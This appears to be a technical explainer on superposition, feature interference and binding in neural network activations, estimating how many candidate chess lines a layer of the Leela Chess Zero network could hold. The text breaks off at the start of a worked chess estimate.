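# How many candidate plans a neural network can hold at once, and what superposition has to do with it

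## What are candidate plans, features and superposition?

A neural network can plan by writing its steps out, as a language model does when it reasons in words, or by working them out inside its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The best-studied case of planning inside activations comes from chess. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes in one board and returns a probability for each legal move, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. On hard puzzles that the network solves, a simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead from its activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy.

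Suppose such a network is given a board with three plausible continuations, each five moves long. Can one layer represent all three at once, distinctly enough for later layers to pick the best? Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along one continuation only, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several. The activations at any one place in a layer form a list of fixed length, and everything the network represents there shares that list. One hypothesis is that this sharing limits how many continuations fit, and that the limit makes trained networks more likely to follow one or a few than many in parallel. No published experiment seems to have measured how many complete continuations fit in a layer as the layer gets wider. For now, the answer has to be inferred from theorems about simpler storage problems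 and from measurements that bear on parts of the question.

### Lines, positions and width

A *line* is a sequence of future moves or steps, and a *candidate plan* is a line the network could follow. In chess, a line includes the opponent's replies. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move (chess players would call it a half-move), so a five-move line contains three moves by the player whose turn it is and two replies. Outside chess, a line might be a route through a graph or a chain of reasoning steps.

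Leela is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer works on a row of *positions*. A language model has one position per word or word fragment, and Leela has one per square of the board, which makes 64. A *layer* is one stage of processing, and Leela has 15. After each layer, every position has an *activation vector*, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the *width*. Leela's width is 768, so a whole layer holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers, but each square has only 768. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move tends to be stored on the squares the move involves, so a line may be spread over several vectors, but the arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single vector.

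### Features and readouts

A list of 768 numbers does not come with labels. The usual way to make sense of it is to treat the vector as a sum of *features*, each with its own direction in the $d$-dimensional space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write this as

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_m w_m,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ says how strongly the feature is present.

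The definition of a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions (any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron) and tentatively favour the last. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to define features as units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. For planning, a looser definition is enough, in which a feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own plan, that the network represents as a direction. Examples could be "there is a black pawn on h6" and "the third move is a rook to h4".

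Of the $m$ features that a vector could express, only the *active features*, $k$ of them, are nonzero on a given input, and $k$ can be far smaller than $m$. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model by the company Anthropic, using dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million learned directions. With each dictionary, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token (a word or word fragment). These counts are only a rough guide to the model's own $m$ and $k$, because they also depend on the dictionaries. About 65% of the largest dictionary's directions never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

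To use a feature, a later layer has to recover it from the sum. A *readout* is any operation that does so, whether a later layer or a researcher's probe performs it. The simplest takes the inner product of the vector with the feature's direction. For directions of length one this gives

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j .$$

The first term is the value the readout should return. The sum after it is *interference*, the false signal that other active features contribute because their directions overlap with $w_i$. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the sum is zero. But a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ such directions, so if there are more than $d$ features, some must overlap.

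### Three features in two dimensions

Three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, are a small enough case to work out by hand. Each pair of directions has an inner product of −½. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the cases with one and with all three features active, and the case with two follows from the same arithmetic. Each active feature has strength 1. The last column applies a ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

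| Active features | Activation vector | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_1$ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | $w_1 + w_2$ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the plane can hold three features without error. With two active, the readout still identifies the right pair but gives each at half strength. A reading of ½ for feature 1 could then mean that feature 1 is active alone at half strength, or at full strength alongside another feature. With all three active, the directions cancel and the vector is identical to the one for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

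If at most two features are active, a readout can recover the two-feature row exactly by subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by ⅔, which gives 1, 1, 0. The same steps give 1, 0, 0 on the first row. So the number of features that fit depends on how many are active together and what the reading layer can compute, as well as on width.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the point about readouts with an even smaller example, in which two features share a single axis, one written as +1 and the other as −1. If each is active independently with probability $p$, a readout with a ReLU fails only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one input in ten thousand. A linear readout, however, can explain at most half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are.

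Training produces such arrangements without anyone specifying them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The benefit of overlap outweighs the interference when the features involved seldom occur together. This matters for planning because considering several plans at once involves activating their features together.

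### Two meanings of "superposition"

Elhage and colleagues use the word *superposition* for what the pentagon shows: a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. Work on reasoning in language models has since given the word another job. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, study *continuous thoughts*, hidden vectors that a language model receives back as its next input in place of a word. The task is to find which of two nodes in a directed graph the model can reach from a starting node. They construct a transformer whose thought after $c$ steps is

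$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v ,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the vector for node $v$. They call this a superposition by analogy with quantum mechanics. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, likewise say that a model reasons in superposition when one hidden state encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. A better name for this is a *mixture of candidates*: one vector that is the sum of several alternatives active at the same time.

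A mixture of candidates can exist without superposition. The construction by Zhu and colleagues is an example, since it assumes that the node vectors are orthonormal (length one, all at right angles). If the model has reached four nodes, reading the thought along any of them gives exactly ½, and reading it along any other node gives exactly 0, so the nodes don't interfere with each other. This requires the thought vector to have at least one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the token is in use.

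Superposition without a mixture is just as easy to produce. If only one feature is active at a time in the plane with three directions, there are still more features than dimensions, but the vector never holds more than one alternative. A larger network could store millions of overlapping features about the board or the text while holding a single plan. Superposition and mixture occur together when someone adds up several word vectors in an ordinary language model. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, so its token vectors overlap, and a sum of them is a mixture of candidates written in superposition. The interference described above limits the number of candidates only in this combined case.

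*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term "task superposition" for when a language model, given a prompt that mixes examples of several tasks, spreads its output probability over the right answers to more than one of them. The paper distinguishes this from feature superposition because task superposition shows most clearly in the model's final output, not in its internal parts. A model can spread probability over several answers without having stored several plans in one vector.

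### What different searches must hold

The number of candidates a vector would need to hold depends on the kind of search. For example, a tree three moves deep with three moves available at every turn contains 3 first moves, 9 two-move sequences and 27 complete lines.

*Single-line look-ahead* picks one move at each depth and ends with one line of three moves. It takes little computation, but if the first move is wrong, the whole line fails unless the search can go back and change it.

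*Beam search* keeps a fixed number $B$ of the best partial lines at each depth. With $B = 2$, it scores the 3 first moves and keeps 2, extends those to 6 sequences and keeps 2, then extends those to 6 again and keeps 2. It ends with two lines, but it must have six available to compare before each of the last two cuts. It may drop a strong line early if the first moves look unpromising.

*Broad parallel expansion* keeps every line, so it ends with all 27. Writing them out separately takes 81 moves, but storing shared opening moves only once reduces this to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. A search may also need to keep only its *search frontier*, the set of states reached so far from which it would expand next, which here contains at most 27 end states. The sum in the formula by Zhu and colleagues records even less, since it lists the nodes that the search has reached without the route to any of them.

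On this scale, the three five-move lines in the chess example count as a beam of three. A tree with three choices at each of five moves contains 243 lines.

### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

The idea that interference narrows a network's planning breaks into four claims, any of which could be false.

The *capacity claim* is that each additional line of moves makes additional features active. At one feature per move, three five-move lines would add at most fifteen active features, which looks small compared with the few hundred active per token in Claude 3 Sonnet. But the network also needs *binding*, a record of which moves belong together and in what order. Without it, a later layer could read out a *recombined line*, with the first move from one plan and the follow-up from another. How much capacity a line uses depends mostly on how much binding requires and how much different lines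 have in common.

According to the *interference claim*, those extra active features distort each other's readings. This is easy to see in the plane with three directions. In 768 dimensions, a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles to each other, in which case each active feature disturbs the others only slightly. How fast these disturbances add up can be calculated from the width, the number of active features and the type of readout.

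The *comparison claim* is stronger because it requires the distortion to be large enough to make the network choose the wrong line. Suppose a network stores the worth of line A as 0.6 and of line B as 0.5, along directions at right angles. A third feature is active at strength 1, and its direction has an inner product of 0.2 with B's and 0 with A's. The network then reads 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, so it ranks the worse line higher. If A were worth 0.9, the same interference would not change the ranking. Detecting that a line is present takes far less precision than ranking two lines of nearly equal worth. For the comparison claim to hold, the interference must also remain after any correction the later layers have learned.

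The last claim is the *narrowing claim*, that these errors lead training to produce networks that hold fewer lines. It is the hardest to test, because networks may narrow their search for reasons unrelated to space. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the loss of alternatives in pretrained language models to next-word training, which rewards commitment to a single token, but in small models trained from scratch they found that accuracy depended much more on width than on depth. A shortage of space or the way a network is trained can therefore make it follow a single line, and observing that behaviour does not show which caused it. A better test would be to widen the network, keep its training otherwise the same, and check whether it then holds more lines.

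## How many features can one activation vector hold and still be read?

The interference claim is the easiest of the four to check, because interference follows from the width and the number of active features. But published answers to how many features fit in a vector of width $d$ differ widely. Some grow exponentially with $d$, some linearly, and some only as its square root. These answers are compatible because they count different things and assume different readouts.

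### Nearly orthogonal directions

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more if small overlaps are acceptable. The result usually cited for this is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that any $m$ points can be mapped linearly into a space of roughly $(\ln m)/\mu^2$ dimensions while changing the distances between them by a factor of at most about $1 \pm \mu$. If the points are unit vectors along $m$ perpendicular axes, the map turns them into $m$ nearly perpendicular vectors. The number of such vectors can therefore grow exponentially with $d$.

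Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove a version with explicit constants. Toss a coin for each component of each vector, and make it $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of $d$ coin tosses, so the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. When that number is less than 1, a suitable set of directions must exist, which is the case for

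$$m < e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

At Leela's width of 768, the formula guarantees about 2,160 directions with overlaps under 0.2, or 32 million with overlaps under 0.3. Doubling the width squares both counts. For overlaps under 0.1 it guarantees only six, fewer than the 768 perpendicular directions that already exist, so the exponential growth only helps once $d\mu^2$ is large.

Whether a network can read several features at once also depends on how their overlaps add up. An overlap of 0.2 between two features is harmless by itself, but if five active features each overlap a sixth, inactive one by 0.2 with the same sign, the sixth gets a false reading of 1, as strong as a real one.

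### From pairs to sums

Suppose $k$ features are active at strength 1 and all directions are random unit vectors. The reading of an inactive feature is then a sum of $k$ inner products. Each has mean zero and variance $1/d$, because the squared components of a unit vector add up to 1 and, in a random one, all $d$ components have the same expected square. Variances of independent terms add, so the noise in the reading has variance $k/d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k/d}$. The reading of an active feature is 1 plus noise from the other $k-1$. If the strengths differ, the sum of their squares replaces $k$, so one feature at strength 3 makes as much noise as nine at strength 1.

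With ten active features and a width of 768, the standard deviation is 0.114, which makes any single reading very safe. But a layer that has to find out which features are active has to get all $m$ readings right, and the largest of $m$ roughly Gaussian noises is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations. The largest false reading is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k\ln m}{d}}.$$

A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 keeps it out if this is below ½, which requires

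$$d \gtrsim 8k\ln m .$$

Halfway is not the best place for the threshold. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so there are many more chances of a false alarm than of a miss, and a higher threshold balances the two better. If the threshold could go all the way up to 1, the requirement would fall to

$$d \gtrsim 2k\ln m .$$

In chess, one feature for each of 1,858 encodable moves at each of five depths gives $m = 9{,}290$, so $\ln m \approx 9.14$. At $d = 768$, the halfway threshold allows about 10 active features, and the best threshold allows about 42.

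The figure of 10 holds up reasonably well. In the Gaussian approximation, about one input in eighteen would still produce at least one false alarm. The figure of 42 is more of a ceiling. With 42 active features the largest false reading is about 1.0, and a threshold at 1 misses around half of the active features, since noise pushes a real reading below 1 as often as above it. With the threshold back at ½, about 150 inactive features would pass along with the 42 real ones. For both kinds of error to be rare, the gap between 0 and 1 has to cover the largest false reading among the inactive features plus the largest shortfall among the active ones:

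$$d \gtrsim 2k\left(\sqrt{\ln m} + \sqrt{\ln k}\right)^2 .$$

At the same width, this allows 17 active features, with a threshold near 0.64. The formula reduces to the simpler $2k\ln m$ when $m$ is so large that $\ln k$ is negligible.

These are leading-order estimates for random codes, accurate only to within a few features. For instance, the largest of 9,290 Gaussian noises is usually closer to 3.8 standard deviations than to the 4.3 that the formula assumes, which would raise the halfway figure from 10 to 13. The total number of possible features has a limited effect because it enters through a logarithm. If a later layer only had to tell 150 candidates apart, the halfway figure would rise to 19. The number of active features, $k$, matters much more. It includes everything the vector represents at that moment, so a description of the board counts toward the same limit as the planned moves.

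### What the reading layer can do

The estimates so far are for typical inputs. Garg and colleagues instead require one fixed linear readout to return every value to within $\varepsilon$ for every combination of at most $k$ active features with strengths between −1 and 1. Some set of $k$ features may all overlap the same feature with the same sign, so their interference doesn't cancel and grows as $k$ rather than $\sqrt k$. To be safe, every overlap has to stay below $\varepsilon/k$. By the bound on random directions, a width of about $4k^2(\ln m)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough. With $\varepsilon = ½$ and the numbers from the chess example, that guarantees a correct reading of only two active features.

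Garg and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement does much better. If $m$ is large enough compared with $k^3$, a linear readout needs a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$. The proof uses the table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature, which has $m$ rows and columns but rank at most $d$. A matrix of such low rank with values near 1 on its diagonal cannot have tiny values everywhere else, so any large group of features must contain a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that at least $2k$ features disturb some single readout by more than $\varepsilon/k$ each. At least $k$ of these disturbances have the same sign, and together they exceed the permitted error. A version of the result for yes-or-no features shows that adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not raise the number of features by much.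 A simple threshold can therefore do much better only by allowing errors on rare inputs.

A more powerful readout gives a much stronger guarantee. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, picks the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the sets that could have produced the vector. With a suitable code, it recovers every combination of $k$ active features exactly, at a width of order $k\log(m/k)$. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so the last row of the table shows results for two plausible values.

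| Readout | Requirement | Width | Active features at $d=768$, $m=9{,}290$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every reading within ½, on every input | $16k^2\ln m$ is enough | 2 |
| Threshold at ½ | correct on most inputs | $8k\ln m$ | 10 |
| Best threshold | false alarms and misses both rare | $2k(\sqrt{\ln m}+\sqrt{\ln k})^2$ | 17 |
| Best threshold | limit for very large $m$ | $2k\ln m$ | 42 |
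| Basis pursuit | exact on every input | of order $k\ln(m/k)$ | about 80 if the constant is 2, 200 if it is 1 |

A transformer layer can apply a linear map and a nonlinearity in one step. Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for each input, so a network could at best approximate it over several layers, for example by identifying the strongest features and subtracting their interference. So 10 to 17 features is a sensible range for one simple reading step on a random code. It is an open question whether trained networks do better by using more layers.

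The choice of readout also affects how to interpret a probe, because a probe that predicts a feature's exact value badly may still detect its presence well. With ten of the 9,290 features active, the noise in a linear reading has about twelve times the variance of the feature itself, which is almost always zero. A constant guess of zero would therefore have a lower squared error than the reading. Even with freely chosen directions, a linear readout can explain only about 8% of the variance on average ($d/m$), according to a bound from Shi and colleagues for uncorrelated features of equal variance. But an active feature's reading is nearly nine standard deviations of the noise above zero, so a threshold detects it easily.

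Overlap between feature directions can also be a misleading measure of interference. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's direction and another feature's readout direction, and a readout need not point the same way as its feature. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the feature directions are almost parallel to one another, and so are all the readout directions, yet every feature remains readable. They add one large shared component to the features and a different one, nearly perpendicular to the first, to the readouts. Readouts lose this freedom to point away from their features if all the vectors have length one and the readings must be very accurate.

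### Fractions of a dimension

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers use to discuss capacity, including the widths for linear readouts and for sparse optimisation. The simplest is the ratio of features to dimensions, about 12 in the chess example, which does not show whether the features can be read. The Welch bound is the lowest possible value for the largest overlap between any two directions, here about 0.035. Information capacity counts the distinct messages a vector can carry, which depends on numerical precision: if each of 768 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector holds up to 6,144 bits. Computational capacity concerns what a layer can compute from its features, which may need more room than storing them.

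The remaining one, *feature capacity*, measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including $i$. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features in opposite directions have ½ each, three in a triangle have ⅔ each, and five in a pentagon have ⅖ each. In all these cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total. Elhage and colleagues call the same measure feature dimensionality.

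Feature capacity describes how features share space, but it doesn't measure how well a readout can recover them. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of ⅔ even when all three are active and no readout can recover them. For planning, capacity would show whether a network had set aside separate space for features of its candidate moves, but not how many of those moves the network can consider together.

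### When training makes features share

So far we have assumed the directions are given, but a network has to learn them and can leave a feature out. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues obtained at 90% sparsity shows that rare features are more likely to share dimensions. They explain why by splitting the training loss by the number of active features.

In a network with a linear output, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the total error, because the interference adds at least as much error as the extra features remove. A ReLU changes this by setting negative interference to zero, so that interference causes no error when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, although it shrinks the real signal too. The network can therefore add directions with little extra error as long as most of the overlaps are negative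 and most inputs have at most one active feature.

In the earlier example, two features can share a single axis, and each is active independently with probability $p$. Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of $p$, while storing both in opposite directions gives $2p^2$, so sharing is better when $p$ is below ½. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, dropping it gives an expected weighted error of $0.1p$ and sharing gives $1.1p^2$, so sharing is better only when $p$ is below about 9%.

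Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first in training runs of this kind. They found abrupt switches between leaving the second feature out, storing both features in the one dimension, and using the dimension for the second feature alone. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature tended to stay at 1 and at ½ as the features became rarer, instead of falling smoothly. At ½, pairs of features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

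Shi and colleagues describe a related model with a different loss function, in which how features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. An on-off feature has a kurtosis above 3 when it is active less than about 21% of the time. The point at which sharing begins therefore depends on the model, but rarer features share more in both.

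Applying this to a network that plans takes some care, because rare features can still be active at the same time. If each of 9,290 features is independently active about once in 929 inputs, an average input has ten active features, and only about one in 2,000 has fewer than two. So the vector as a whole hardly ever has just one active feature, the case in which negative interference does no harm. The toy networks partly avoid this problem by arranging features in small groups, such as pairs or pentagons. The groups lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so only features in the same group interfere. But a pentagon holds 2.5 features per dimension, and the chess example needs 12. With that many, each feature must overlap with a larger group, and several members of a group will more often be active together.

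### Bits per neuron

Another way to measure the limit is to count how much information a reader can recover. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) does this for a vector that stores a sequence of symbols. Each of $D$ possible symbols has a random vector of $N$ components. At every step, the network multiplies the stored vector by a fixed matrix and adds the next symbol's vector, so the number of times a symbol's vector has been multiplied shows how long ago it arrived. To read the symbol from a given step, the network undoes the multiplications since that step, compares the result with all $D$ symbol vectors and picks the best match.

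After $M$ symbols, the ratio of signal to noise is $\sqrt{N/M}$, the same as the $\sqrt{d/k}$ that follows from the derivation above. The theory requires that

- the components of the symbol vectors are independent and follow the same distribution;
- the matrix preserves the mean and variance of every component;
- repeated multiplication takes of order $N$ steps before it produces vectors that resemble earlier ones.

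The capacity calculation also assumes that the symbols arrive uniformly at random. The shape of the distribution has no effect when many symbols are stored, and simulations of several standard coding schemes matched the same curve.

Frady and colleagues derive that a vector needs about $4M\ln\frac{D-1}{2\varepsilon}$ components to hold $M$ symbols, each drawn from $D$ possibilities, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of misreading a symbol. They also quote an older estimate by Tony Plate, $8M\ln(D/\varepsilon)$, which has the same form as the halfway-threshold rule. By the newer formula, a vector with 768 components can hold 26 characters, each a letter or a space (27 possibilities), with 1% errors. Those characters carry about 120 bits, or 0.16 bits per component.

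The maximum is higher, at nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for 27 symbols and about 0.5 when there are many more, but the memory only reaches it when it is so full that individual readings often fail. At 768 components, their formula puts the maximum for 27 symbols at around 125 stored symbols, with about a third of them misread. That many errors may be acceptable in a message with enough redundancy to correct them, but much less so in a chess plan, where one wrong move can spoil the line. Half a bit per neuron is therefore an upper limit on the information in such a code, and a network can only store less than that if the readings have to be dependable.

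Some of this loss comes from adding vectors together. Frady and colleagues compare the memory with a code that gives each complete sequence its own pattern of +1s and −1s and reaches a full bit per neuron. That code does not store a sum of alternatives, and it fails under small amounts of noise that a superposed code tolerates.

They also tested whether learning could improve on random vectors. They used gradient descent to train the encoding and decoding matrices of a linear network with 1,000 neurons, keeping the matrix that marks position fixed. Accuracy rose until it matched the theory for random codes, then stopped improving. With too much training, it sometimes fell when the memory was heavily loaded.

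### Are trained codes better than random ones?

That result might suggest that random codes are about as good as codes get. For features that occur independently, geometry supports the idea. The average squared overlap between $m$ unit directions cannot fall below

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)},$$

a bound that Shi and colleagues give in terms of total overlap. For random directions the average is $1/d$. In the chess example, the best possible arrangement therefore reduces the average noise variance by only 8%, which raises the halfway estimate from 10 active features to 11. Spreading the directions more evenly helps far more when there are fewer features. With 1,536 features in 768 dimensions it halves the noise, and with 768 it removes the noise entirely.

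A trained network can gain more if its inputs are not uniformly random, a gain that the experiment by Frady and colleagues could not show. The bound counts positive and negative overlaps alike, but if the reading layer applies a ReLU or a threshold, a negative overlap does harm only when both features are active. A network can therefore make fewer errors on real inputs than the random estimate predicts if it places its large negative overlaps between features that rarely occur together. For example, 768 dimensions can hold 1,536 features as 768 pairs, where the two features in a pair point in opposite directions and different pairs are at right angles. These features can be read without error as long as the two in a pair never occur together.

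There is some evidence for this from small networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. They found that overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within them, and that some overlaps between the sets were very large and negative. A network might save space in a similar way with candidate moves that exclude each other, but not if it needs to hold them at the same time to compare them.

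Olah and colleagues also looked at features that were independent and active only 0.1% of the time. In fully trained networks, the overlaps stayed below a clear limit. Random directions have no such limit. Among 9,290 of them at a width of 768, the typical overlap is 0.036, but the worst pair reaches about 0.2. Removing the worst pairs helps most when only a few features are active, because a single large overlap can then cause most of the noise. When ten or more are active, the noise comes mainly from many small overlaps, which remain even when the largest are removed. Olah and colleagues' note is informal, and they ask readers to have low confidence in its results. It also covers only toy networks, so it is weak evidence about how Leela or a language model arranges its features.

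The random estimate can also understate interference. It assumes that the features active together have unrelated directions, but similar moves in the same position may well have similar directions. If the ten active features each overlap some inactive feature by 0.05 with the same sign, they produce a false reading of 0.5, more than four times the standard deviation the random estimate predicts.

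## How much room does a whole line of moves take?

At a width of 768, one simple reading step can handle about 10 to 17 active features on a random code. Dividing by five doesn't show that a vector holds two or three five-move lines, because a set of moves doesn't specify how those moves form lines.

Take two lines, A and B, that differ at every move. Suppose the layer has a feature for each combination of move and depth, such as "rook to h4 as the third move", and stores both lines by adding up their ten features:

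$$h = a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5 + b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_5 .$$

A later layer can recover the two moves at each depth, but not which of them belongs to line A. Picking one move per depth gives 2⁵ = 32 lines, of which 2 are real and 30 mix moves from both. With three stored lines, 240 of the 243 possible lines are mixtures. More width doesn't help, because other pairs of lines, such as $a_1b_2a_3b_4a_5$ and $b_1a_2b_3a_4b_5$, produce exactly the same sum.

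Some recombined lines are easy to reject because they are illegal. If A begins with a rook move to h4 and continues with the capture of that rook, the capture is impossible after B's first move. Other recombined lines are legal but misleading. One might join a strong attack from A to a reply from B that no sensible opponent would play against that attack, and so look better than either of the real lines.

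The missing information amounts to only four bits, because there are 16 ways to sort the ten moves into two lines. The moves themselves take roughly 104 bits. The hard part is writing the four extra bits in a form that later layers can use.

### A separate place for every move

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proposed a general remedy. Each place in a structure, such as "second move of line A", has a vector $r$, and each thing that could fill it has a vector $f$. Their *tensor product* is the table of all products $r_i f_j$, and the network stores a structure as the sum of these tables, one for each filled place. To find what fills a place, the network multiplies the sum by that place's vector. If the place vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the other terms become zero and the result is exactly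 $f$.

For example, suppose the place "first move of A" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "first move of B" has (0.8, −0.6). A's move is (1, 1) and B's is (1, −1). The summed table has the rows (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4), and each entry depends on both moves. Adding 0.6 times the first row to 0.8 times the second gives (1, 1), which is A's move.

The number of dimensions the table needs is the number of places times the length of a move vector. Three five-move lines have 15 places, so at a width of 768 each move vector can have 51 components. This gives no more room than letting 15 tagged moves share all 768 dimensions. Two random move vectors of 51 components typically overlap by about 0.14, and the noise in each reading of the shared dimensions would be $\sqrt{15/768}$, which is also 0.14. With the tensor product, though, a move overlaps only with the alternatives for its own place, not with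 moves in other places.

Each place in the line holds one move at a time, so the network can use a compact code for it. The simplest version gives every place its own block of coordinates, like a register in a computer. Frady and colleagues describe a code of this kind, which writes each of 16 possible symbols as four binary digits and puts the digits of successive symbols side by side. Eleven binary digits are enough for all the move labels in chess, so a five-move line takes 55 coordinates, and 768 coordinates can hold 13 such lines without interference.

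Separate blocks are vulnerable to noise because two moves can differ in a single digit. If ten unrelated features of ordinary strength were active in the same vector, about one line in five would contain a wrong digit, by the same arithmetic as before. With thirty such features, nearly every line would. Separate blocks still compare well with the other codes in this section on capacity alone.

Registers also need support from the rest of the network, which has to send each line to its own block and, in a later layer, use separate weights to recognise the same rook move in each of 65 places. The blocks take up space even when the position offers only one sensible line. Smolensky treats registers as a special case of the tensor product and argues against them because they confine each variable to one region of the network when it could be spread over all of it. Even if registers fit, training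 might not find them.

A tensor product can also bind the moves of a line to one another without tags, by multiplying all five move vectors together. The number of dimensions grows exponentially with the length of the line. With four components per move, the product has 4⁵ = 1,024 entries, more than Leela's width. With three, it has 243 entries and would fit, but three components are far too few to keep more than a thousand moves apart.

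Qiu (2023) proves in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* that this growth is unavoidable if the code must be perfect. Suppose each sequence has a detector that works linearly on sums of sequences and returns exactly 1 for its own sequence and exactly 0 for any other. These detectors are linearly independent, so the space needs at least one dimension for every possible sequence. Any binding that compresses the result into fewer dimensions must introduce errors. But a network that plans can tolerate small errors, so the theorem doesn't rule out storing a few lines approximately.

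### Binding without extra dimensions

The best-known compressed method comes from Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*. It combines two vectors of length $n$ into a third of the same length by *circular convolution*:

$$t_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\, x_{j-k},$$

where the subscripts wrap around at the ends. This is the tensor product's table with its entries added up along diagonals, which reduces $n^2$ numbers to $n$. If $c$ is a tag for "second move of line A" and $x$ is a move, then $t$ records that the two belong together. Several such records can be added into one vector.

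A related operation, circular correlation, recovers the move approximately:

$$y_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k\, t_{k+j}.$$

With random vectors, $y$ is the original move plus noise, and the noise is about as large as the move even when the trace contains only one pair. But the noise is spread over all $n$ components, so $y$ still resembles the right move much more than any other. A second memory that stores the clean move vectors can then find the closest match.

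So the trace can be used to identify its contents, but it doesn't reproduce them accurately. In Plate's example, a vector of 512 elements comfortably stores three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. The pairs carry just under 60 bits, or 0.12 bits per element. At that rate, 768 elements would hold about 90 bits. A five-move chess line takes 54, so the vector would have room for one line and most of another.

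This load is comfortably below the maximum. Frady and colleagues showed that convolution with a fixed tag is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, so their formula for random codes also applies to this scheme. It implies that 768 components can hold 16 tagged chess moves with a 1% chance of misreading each. That is enough for three complete lines, each of which would be read without a mistake about 95% of the time.

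The result also lets us treat a tagged move, such as "rook to h4, third move, line A", as another feature with its own direction. The network doesn't have to compute a convolution to use it, and the usual interference formulas apply.

Differences in strength can also roughly mark which line a move belongs to. If the network writes all of A's moves at strength 1 and all of B's at 0.6, a later layer can assign the stronger move at each depth to A. In 768 dimensions, it would make a mistake on about one input in 500 with nothing else active, and on about one in four with twenty other features active. The method fails altogether if the two lines have nearly equal strengths.

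### A worked estimate for chess

The chess numbers in this section are rough estimates for random codes, and nobody has checked them against a trained network. They apply to the vector for just one of Leela's 64 squares.

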